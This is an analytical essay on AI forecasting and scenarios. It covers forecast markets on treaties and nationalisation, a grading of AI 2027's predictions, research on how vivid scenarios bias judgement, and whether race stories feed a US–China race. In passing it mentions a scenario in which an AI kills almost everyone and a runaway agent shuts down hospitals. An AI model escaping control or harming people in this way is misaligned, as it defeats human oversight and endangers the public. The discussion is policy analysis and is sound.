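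On the broader question of any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development", Metaculus showed a 19 percent chance by 2030 and 30 percent by 2035 in July 2025. A month later, in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, the figures were 16 and 25 percent, but only 22 people had answered. The 2023 workshop also produced an estimate of 16 percent, for a treaty by 2030 requiring "mutual transparency over large training runs". These questions describe different agreements, so the similar numbers don't confirm one another. But they show that forecasters already considered an agreement unlikely before 2026, though far from impossible.

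The exact wording of these questions matters a great deal. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed to create for reporting AI incidents would leave all of them unanswered, because it is not a treaty and doesn't limit or monitor how anyone develops AI. Yet it is the sort of event that a reader of Diplomacy would look for.

In May 2025, the forecast for *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* was 12 percent, with a deadline at the end of that year. To count, a company had to say that it was "pausing all training runs above a certain size" for safety reasons, but the pause could be of any length. A one-day halt would have qualified, but a months-long pause of only the company's riskiest work would not. Companies did pause parts of their work after the accidents of 2026, and a question worded like this could have missed it.

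In the same set of Metaculus questions on AI futures, 34 forecasters also gave a 78 percent chance that governments would respond inadequately if AI killed more than a million people before 2050.

Forecasts can also help governments decide what to negotiate. In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), an Institute for Security and Technology project with Metaculus, professional forecasters estimate which confidence-building measures could succeed between nuclear powers, beginning with the United States and China. Diplomats could then focus on measures with a reasonable chance of success instead of a comprehensive treaty that few people expect.

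### Choosing signposts

A signpost is useful if it is much more likely in one future than in the others. Suppose an analyst gives a race a 30 percent chance and then sees an event that would happen 60 percent of the time in a race and 15 percent of the time without one. The chance of a race rises to (0.3 × 0.6)/(0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.15), or about 63 percent. If the event would instead happen 40 percent of the time without a race, the chance rises only to about 39 percent.

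Government control of an AI company is a popular signpost. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 20 percent, and by June 2026 the estimate was 23 percent. But a president might take over a company to win a race or to stop its researchers from building something dangerous, so analysts would have to look at what the government did next, such as whether it kept the company's safety tests.

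These estimates are also very uncertain. *USG Role in Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop that asked participants how likely a project led by the US government was to build the first AI of a certain very advanced level, assuming someone in the United States did so first by 2035. The average answer was 34 percent, with subject experts averaging 40 percent and forecasters 28. The average 90 percent confidence interval ran from 11 to 61 percent. Participants thought the most likely form was a consortium led by the government, at 14 percent, and gave nationalising a company only 4 percent. Analysts who watch only for nationalisation would therefore probably miss a state programme.

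Small movements in a betting market can be meaningless. Octagon AI reports that the price of a contract on the government taking control of an AI company before 2030 fell from 43 to 34 percent on 16 April 2026 and returned to 43 percent two days later. Octagon AI found no explanation for either change.

Other questions match the scenarios more closely. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the American lead over China to be about two months at the start of 2027 on each of three measures. Big AI requires a lead of more than a year. The forecasters also gave a 69 percent chance of "yes" on a question titled "Chinese Model Chinese Chips". The signpost suggested earlier for export controls was a leading Chinese model trained on Chinese chips. If the question measures that, officials should already be preparing for the controls to fail.

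### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo and his co-authors included many dates and amounts in *AI 2027*, so people can check much of it. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares how fast AI advanced with how fast it advances in the story. If something takes six months in the story and twelve in reality, the real pace is 50 percent of the story's.

The forecasters estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted. For example, they had predicted a best score of 85 percent on a well-known coding test by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly higher than the $18 billion they had predicted. They judged that most of the predictions they couldn't quantify were on schedule.

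The 65 percent depends on how they combined the results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so they averaged within each category first. Using categories is sensible because companies buy computing power, and its growth doesn't directly show what AI can do. But a plain average of the 15 gives 75 percent, a difference as large as the later revision made, and the median is 84 percent.

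That revision came in August 2026, when the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70 to 90 percent and used about 75 percent as a working figure. At that pace, a leading company would reach the point in mid-2027 where it would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. The project had also dropped some old predictions from the comparison, including one about a mid-2025 coding test score that had fallen well short. The rise from 65 to 75 percent therefore partly reflects the change in which predictions were counted and doesn't measure how much AI sped up.

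*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), by an outsider in Hamburg who helps organisations adopt AI, grades the story differently. It follows 53 predictions and in April 2026 rated 27 of them as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Four were behind, 13 were only beginning to emerge, and the other nine could not yet be tested. It found that predictions about safety, security and government were doing better than those about capability. But the count weights easy and daring predictions equally, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues admit that some of their correct statements were already true when they published them.

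### Did the geopolitical predictions get the same treatment?

*AI 2027* is as much about a race as about software, but the 65 and 75 percent figures don't measure the intentions of China or the American government.

| Prediction | What the graders found | Part of the pace figure? |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on a coding test by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Yes, in February |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | About $20 billion | Yes |
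| American rivals are 3 to 9 months behind the leader | 0 to 2 months | No |
| China's best models are about six months behind | About four months on one index, perhaps more | No |
| China's leading company has a certain computing budget | Too little data to grade | No |
| Beijing brings its AI projects together in mid-2026 | No sign of it | No |

In *AI 2027*, the leading American company wants "to win the twin arms races against China" and its American competitors. The February grading quotes this passage and comments on how much AI helps with research, but gives no verdict on the race with China. In August, the graders acknowledged that "China Wakes Up", the part of the story set in mid-2026, had not happened yet, and added, "We aren't China experts". The miss didn't lower the score.

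Some of the difference is justified. Graders can look up a test score but not whether an executive wants to beat China. A pace also makes little sense for a decision that a government either takes or doesn't, such as Beijing nationalising its AI companies.

But forecasters can strictly score predictions about many political events. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues describe government-backed tournaments in which teams gave probabilities for world events and the team with the lowest average Brier score won. The State of AI Report, an annual review written by investors, grades its geopolitical predictions the same way as its other predictions, so readers can see the misses. Its predictions scored 38 percent on geopolitics and 63 percent on research, but the comparison means little because only four geopolitical predictions had been graded, with one hit, one partial hit and two misses.

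The same review shows a drawback of strict deadlines. In 2018 its authors predicted that access to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would become part of the trade war between the United States and China. They graded this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 American export controls centred on chips. "China Wakes Up" could also turn out to be late rather than wrong, so a fair grade would record both the missed date and any later success.

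Others have written questions that would allow a stricter test. *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025) announced a series of Metaculus questions in June 2025 on the story's claims about technology, the race between countries and government oversight. The AI Futures Project helped with the questions. In October 2025, traders in a separate betting market, *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, put the chance that the Chinese Communist Party would nationalise AI research at 13 percent, and the chance that the leading American company would earn $45 billion in 2026 at 70 percent.

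*AI 2027* gives no probabilities, so it has no Brier score. If nationalisation didn't happen by the end of 2026, a reader who had taken the story as a 70 percent forecast that it would happen would score 0.49, and a trader who said 13 percent would score about 0.02.

The August update also changed the basis of the AI Futures Project's forecasts, which now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down. The project had previously been unclear about this, and some of its forecasters had made that assumption while others had hardly considered it. Anyone who quotes the project's dates as a prediction of what will happen has to add a separate estimate of whether governments or companies will slow AI development.

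## Can a scenario mislead its readers or feed the race it describes?

A story such as *AI 2027* is a chain of events, and the probability of the whole chain falls quickly as it gets longer. If a story has ten steps and each is 90 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that the whole story happens is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If each step is 80 percent likely, the chance is about 11 percent. A reader who checks the steps one at a time may object to none of them and still end up believing a story that will probably not happen.

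Detail lowers the probability of a story but tends to make it more convincing. Compare two statements:

- The United States and China will sign a treaty limiting AI by 2035.
- A runaway AI agent will shut down hospitals in both countries, and the United States and China will sign a treaty limiting AI by 2035.

The second can't be more likely than the first, because every future in which both events happen is also one in which the treaty happens, and the two countries might sign for some other reason. It may still seem more likely because it gives a reason for the treaty. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the name "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone.

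Critics of scenarios can misuse the arithmetic too. A story with a 35 percent chance may still be far likelier than any other equally detailed story. Its main conclusion is also likelier than the whole story, since other events could lead to it. For example, Beijing could race without combining its AI projects as it does in *AI 2027*. The steps in a story also often depend on each other. If two events each have a 50 percent chance but always happen together, the chance of both is 50 percent, not 25.

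### Experiments on imagining the future

Just imagining an event can make people expect it. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested this with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record.

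Some students also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, but this made no further difference. Carroll concluded that people treat an event as more likely when it comes to mind easily, a habit known as the availability heuristic. If so, a vivid scenario could sway readers even if they paid little attention to its reasoning. The students knew they were only imagining, so telling readers that a scenario is not a prediction may not protect them.

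Scenarios can mislead experts too. For his 2005 book on political forecasting, Philip Tetlock had specialists work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. According to Econlib (2006), the probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent beforehand. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158 percent, although only one of the outcomes could happen. Each path to a break-up, such as Quebec seceding and Alberta drifting towards the United States, seemed plausible while the experts were thinking about it, and they didn't lower the other probabilities to compensate.

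A reader of AI scenarios could easily do the same. Suppose an official thinks that one of the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios must happen, and gives each a 30 percent chance. The total is 150 percent. Dividing each number by 1.5 brings the total down to 100, but the resulting 20 percent estimates may still be inaccurate. In a review of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte reports that imagining a scenario raises its apparent likelihood more when it involves change than when things stay the same. If the official has overrated Take-off more than Plateau, dividing both by 1.5 leaves Take-off too high relative to Plateau.

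The effect was also larger for specialists than for people from other fields. It was larger for those Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and question their own, than for hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea. Foxes are usually better forecasters, but when the experts learned that their totals were impossible, foxes tended to move towards the estimates they had formed during the exercise, while hedgehogs tended to return to their original ones. Econlib adds that the experts had raised their estimates for events that did not happen. According to LeCompte, there is limited evidence that the exercises reduced accuracy.

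Tetlock found the same problem with alternative histories, where the probabilities again added up to well over 100 percent. Anyone who has just worked through how a standstill on the hydrogen bomb might have held may therefore overrate its chances. But imagining alternative histories also helped experts remember more accurately what they had once predicted.

### When scenarios help

Experiments on how scenarios affect confidence have had mixed results. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker found that business students gave wider ranges for figures such as profit margins and market share after using scenarios, which is an improvement if they began too sure of themselves. But his study had no control group. In a 1996 study that did have one, Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite effect, with psychology students becoming more confident in fifty-year forecasts of such things as world population and the murder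 rate in Chicago.

In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when only the wording of the options changes. For example, a manager might approve a project with a 70 percent chance of success but reject one with a 30 percent chance of failure. Scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, although the students rated that quality themselves.

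The most realistic evidence comes from freight transport. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) describe workshops they ran for American transport agencies that were choosing roads, railways and port facilities for the next 30 years. The participants were executives, officials and other specialists whose advice the agencies intended to use.

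1. Before the workshop, each expert recommended for or against every investment and gave a level of confidence.
2. Each expert then spent the morning on one scenario, discussed what it would mean for the region, and divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful they would be in it.
3. After lunch, the groups presented their results to each other, and everyone looked for investments that were useful in most of the scenarios and wasteful in none.

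Experts answered the original questions again after the morning and at the end of the day. In the first workshop, they changed 55 percent of their judgements, but the share of "highly certain" answers stayed at 46 percent. In the second, they changed 69 percent, and average confidence barely changed. Using several scenarios therefore left the experts' overall confidence about the same, but they came to prefer more flexible investments.

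After the morning session, experts favoured an investment more than before if it was useful in their scenario, and less if it was not. Phadnis and colleagues had assigned the scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so supporters of a project could not have picked a future that suited it. Like these experts at midday, an official who reads only *AI 2027* has seen only one scenario. Reading both endings would not help much with the question of a race, because the United States and China are already racing before the story branches.

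Neither the number of scenarios nor expertise fully explains why some studies found benefits and others found harm. Tetlock's study found harm even though its experts considered many futures. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that Schoemaker's students may have done better than Kuhn and Sniezek's because they knew their subject, but knowing the subject made Tetlock's experts more vulnerable.

The task seems to matter more. Tetlock's experts estimated how likely each future was right after immersing themselves in its details, whereas the freight planners judged whether a new port would be useful in each future, which they could do without believing in any of them. Testing an AI policy against several scenarios is like the planners' task, while reading a single story to learn what will happen is closer to what Tetlock's experts did.

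The reader's starting point probably matters too. Wider ranges and a total of 158 percent could both come from taking more possibilities seriously. That would help an official who is certain there will be a race, but could harm an analyst who already has sensible probabilities.

To avoid being misled, an analyst can estimate the chance of a general event before reading about particular ways it could happen. For example, the analyst might put the chance of any treaty limiting AI by 2035 at 20 percent, then allot 12 percentage points to treaties that follow an accident, 5 to treaties that follow an election and 3 to everything else. A gripping story about an accident might then persuade the analyst to shift points to that route from the others, but to raise the total, the analyst would have to explain why a treaty had become more likely overall.

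The organisers of the forecasting tournaments described earlier taught some participants to use scenarios and warned them against predicting too much change or letting their probabilities add up to more than 100 percent. Tetlock still sees a use for scenarios, and in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (2021), he and Scoblic return to their proposal to combine scenarios with forecasts.

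### How a race story could come true

A scenario about an AI race might help to start one. If American leaders come to believe that China is racing, they may decide to race too. If Chinese leaders then respond to the American programme with their own, the belief becomes true. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that the language of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict, and they looked for ways of talking about AI that would encourage cooperation instead.

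Whether a story has this effect depends on which game the countries are in. In the earlier example of two countries deciding whether to race, suppose one country's leaders think there is a 50 percent chance that their rival will hold back. They then read a persuasive race story and lower their estimate to 30 percent. The table shows their better choice before and after reading it, with the average payoffs for racing and for holding back.

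| Chance of control with one racer and with two | Before the story | After the story |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | Race (−1.5 against −6.5) | Race (−4.1 against −9.1) |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | Hold back (−10.5 against −9.5) | Race (−12.7 against −13.3) |
| 0.4 and 0.2 | Hold back (−26 against −14) | Hold back (−28.4 against −19.6) |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | Race (−5.5 against −6.5) | Hold back (−9.7 against −9.1) |

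The story starts a race only in the second row, the stag hunt, where each country wants to copy the other. It changes nothing in the first and third rows. In the last row, the game of chicken, it discourages racing, because a country that expects its rival to race does better by holding back.

A scenario can also change what leaders believe about controlling AI. The race ending of *AI 2027* shows China close behind, which may make readers more eager to hurry, but it also shows an AI killing almost everyone. A reader whose estimates of control fell from 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.2 would hold back even if certain that China was racing. The same scenario could therefore lead one reader to hurry and another to hold back, depending on which part each found more convincing.

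In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission's report cited no evidence that the Chinese government was pursuing AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, argued that if Congress adopted the proposal, it could start the arms race that the commission believed was already under way.

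Supporters of a crash programme usually reply that China would race whatever the United States did. If they are right, American talk of a race can't be the cause. The dispute is therefore about how China would behave if the United States held back, which nobody has observed.

Mateusz also considers what happens if the story about the prize is false and no one can reach it. The result could be a lasting danger resembling RAND's "Cold War 2", with proxy wars and perhaps AI systems in charge of nuclear weapons.

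History supports the first half of the mechanism more clearly than the second. Compton's warning about a German bomb helped speed up American work, although Germany was not racing and did not start racing in response. Mateusz cites the Soviet Union's decision to build a nuclear arsenal as a reaction to the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But the Soviet Union was reacting to an actual weapon, which is much stronger evidence of a rival's intentions than a published scenario.

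### Have the stories changed policy?

Evidence that officials read a story or repeat its language shows at most that the story influenced them. To show that it affected policy, someone would have to establish that policy would have been different without it.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare three statements about AI's future: one by MIRI, one by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster progress, and one by the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on present harms such as surveillance and inequality. They argue that all three treat the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the remedy each proposes. They find similar assumptions in government policy, such as a 2025 executive order by President Trump that calls on the United States to "act decisively to retain global leadership" in AI.

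The resemblance could have many causes. Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route, and suggest interviewing the people involved. Their description of MIRI as fatalistic is debatable, because MIRI's claim is conditional, like the 2015 open letter's warning about AI weapons. MIRI believes disaster will follow unless governments stop the development of superintelligence.

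Bareis and Katzenbach studied policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all four governments present AI as inevitable and disruptive. They describe a kind of lock-in, in which governments that have invested in a promised future need returns on the money and feel obliged to keep the promise. A story could therefore continue to shape policy after officials had stopped believing it.

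*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, after Trump's order and the commission's call for a Manhattan Project, so it can't have caused either. The 2024 essays by Aschenbrenner and Amodei are more plausible causes, and Mateusz thinks they did the most to spread the idea of a race for world domination. But in 2020, a House Armed Services Committee report had already recommended winning "the AI race".

Vice President Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. In the same interview he worried that a pause might leave Americans "enslaved", the kind of fear that leads to disaster in the scenario's race ending. His reaction suggests that a reader can accept the scenario's picture of the rivalry without drawing the intended conclusion. But he had already argued at a summit in Paris that February that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI,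 so *AI 2027* may not have changed his mind.

There is even less evidence about readers in Beijing. If American stories had a strong effect there, we would expect China's leaders to have moved towards a crash programme after 2024. They have spent heavily on domestic chips, but American export controls give them a practical reason to do that. Their restrained response to the November 2026 restrictions also suggests they had not come to believe in a winner-takes-all race. They may, however, be hiding their plans or may respond later.

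An experiment could at least measure the effect on beliefs. Researchers could randomly assign congressional staff to read the race ending of *AI 2027*, the first part of *AI 2040: Plan A*, or an unrelated text of the same length. A few weeks later, they could ask how likely China is to be racing, how likely developers are to keep control of AI, and whether the staff would support a negotiated pause. If the race ending made staff think Chinese racing was more likely but developer control less likely, the table above suggests that it could shift policy in either direction.

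### Could stories of cooperation do harm too?

Stories of cooperation can also mislead, for the same psychological reasons. A detailed account of inspectors tracking chips may make verification seem solved, although nobody has built the monitoring equipment. Leaders who then overestimate their rival's restraint may stop preparing for it to cheat, as the Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention.

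In the stag hunt above, suppose the real chance that a rival will hold back is 20 percent, but leaders who read a hopeful story believe it is 50 percent. They hold back and get −15.2 on average, when racing would have averaged −13.8. Leaders can also lose by being too pessimistic. If the real chance is 50 percent and they think it is 30, they race and get −10.5 instead of −9.5. These figures leave out the rival's response, which could make the second mistake worse because the rival may start racing too.

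Readers may also suspect that a cooperative scenario serves whoever is ahead. Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan that way, and Chinese leaders could see a freeze on AI the same way while American models are months ahead. But an agreement can also favour the country behind, as Plan A's enforced tie would. A proposal's terms are a better guide to whose interests it serves than the label "cooperative".

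Scenario writers have partly answered both charges in the way they build their stories. Anyone who reads both *AI 2027* and Plan A finds a route out of the race as well as a route to disaster. Some writers, including the Foresight Institute, also warn readers not to take their stories as predictions, though Carroll's results give some reason to doubt that such a warning is enough.

The reply to the charge of complacency is stronger. Plan A expects cheating and gives itself a low chance of adoption, and MIRI's researchers are just as frank about the lack of political will for their proposal. Someone who read either proposal closely would be unlikely to conclude that peace will come without effort. But someone who hears only that experts have found a way to stop the race could still conclude that, and busy officials are much more likely to see summaries than full scenarios.
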